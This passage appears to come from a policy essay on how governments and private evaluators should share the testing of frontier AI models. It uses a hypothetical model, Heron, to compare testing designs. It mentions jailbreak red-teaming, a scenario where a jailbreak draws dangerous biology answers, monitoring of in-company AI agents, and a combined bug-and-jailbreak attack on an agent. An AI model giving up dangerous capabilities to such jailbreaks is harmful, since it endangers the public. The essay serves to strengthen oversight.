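Evaluators also need somewhere to take a report if the company ignores it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they take a serious problem first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually, if those fail, to a government. The accord provides for escalation only as far as the board.

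### When several governments want the same model

A company that meets one government's testing requirements may have to repeat the process for another. Ten governments, counting the EU, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, according to CEPA. Vietnam's AI law requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes, as Cooley notes.

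Most of these institutes don't test unreleased frontier models, so the burden of repeated testing is still mainly a future concern, but it could quickly become serious. If five governments each tested a model for 20 business days, one after another, the company would wait about five months, longer than the twelve weeks Anthropic took to replace Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1. The governments could all test at once and finish in four weeks, but the company would have to set up five secure connections and answer five teams' questions, often the same ones.

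Some AI executives want a single standard. Sam Altman has called for an American-led forum to set one, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body, CEPA reports. An American standard would suit American companies but be less useful to governments that don't want to rely on classified American assessments, which is one reason they set up institutes. Herbie Bradley, who helped establish the British institute, doubts that any single evaluator could set standards for the whole world.

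Governments can share results without agreeing on a single standard. Medical device regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil share a programme in which one audit of a manufacturer serves all five countries, but each still makes its own decision. Around thirty countries accept one another's Common Criteria certificates, though generally only for more basic levels of testing, and a country can refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

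AI testing could follow the same pattern. One institute would lead on each model and share its methods, transcripts and results with the others. Tests that use published hacking techniques or ordinary biology would be easy to share. Intelligence about plots could go only to close allies, and the details of tests for nuclear risks often couldn't be shared with anyone. Bradley can imagine sending even China warnings about catastrophic dangers, for example if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a warning needs to contain little more than the model's name and what it can do.

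Institutes that rely on each other's test results are more likely to miss dangers than institutes that each run their own tests. Suppose each institute has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three institutes test separately, with different methods, the chance that all three miss it is about 3% (0.3³). If two of them accept the third's result, the chance stays at 30%. A good compromise would be for the lead institute to run the full set of tests while the others spend a few days on tests of their own design, preferably in the subjects they know best.

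The bigger obstacle is trust. Marta Granados Hernández, who wrote the CEPA article, thinks London is the best place for the world's independent reviews, and quotes Bradley calling Britain's partnership with the American government "very robust". (Her fellowship carries the name of Google, which has an interest in avoiding fourteen separate tests.) But in October Washington was reported to have asked companies to keep new models from the British institute. If Britain had been the lead tester for a dozen other countries, all of them would have lost their early warning at once. A sharing agreement would therefore need to entitle at least two institutes, in different countries, to test each model.

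### One new model under two designs

Heron is a hypothetical AI model that can break into well-defended networks and is better than most biologists at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. The company that built it has spent 220 working days of staff time testing it, and outsiders will now test it too. The numbers in the table are invented, but the jobs all came up in 2025 and 2026.

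| Job | Company's days | Outsiders' days | Outside tester if the government does only secret work | Outside tester if an agency tests everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with known techniques | 40 | 20 | Private evaluator | Agency |
| Attacks on classified networks | 0 | 15 | Agency | Agency |
| Laboratory skills and planning an attack | 60 | 30 | Private evaluator | Agency |
| Steps where intelligence suggests that real plotters are stuck | 0 | 10 | Agency | Agency |
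| Jailbreaks | 100 | 50 | Private evaluator | Agency |
| Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | 20 | 25 | Private evaluator | Nobody |

An agency that tests everything spends 125 days on Heron, 100 of them on subjects the company has already covered. If the government does only the secret work, it spends 25 days and repeats nothing. Private evaluators then spend 125 days repeating the company's work, including the 25 on monitoring, and the company or a charity pays. Anyone concerned mainly about wasted public money should prefer this design. It doesn't reduce repetition, but people who object to that probably shouldn't mind, since a second search for jailbreaks is often worth having.

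The agency that tests everything does not monitor the company's own agents, because it runs its copy of Heron on government computers. It could send staff to work inside the company, but would then need more of them.

A government agency may also have too few testers. With 20 testers, it has 400 working days in a four-week window, enough to test three models like Heron. If four companies finish a model in the same month, one has to wait or accept a less thorough test. The shortage would be worse for secret work, because the agency can't bring in a weapons scientist from a consultancy for two weeks.

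Splitting the work by secrecy creates a different gap. Suppose the private red team finds a jailbreak that gets Heron to answer one in five dangerous biology questions, but the answers it sees are unremarkable. Meanwhile, the agency tests a helpful-only version and finds that Heron can solve the exact problem that has held up a known terrorist group. The agency is only mildly worried because the ordinary version refuses to discuss that problem. Both report a modest risk to the company, but neither has tested whether the jailbreak gets the ordinary version to solve the terrorist group's problem.

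CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on one team seeing both the software bugs and the model's weakness. When two teams each have half of an attack, someone has to be responsible for combining them. In Heron's case, the red team could give the agency its best jailbreaks a few days before the test ends, and the agency could try them on its secret questions without showing the red team the questions.
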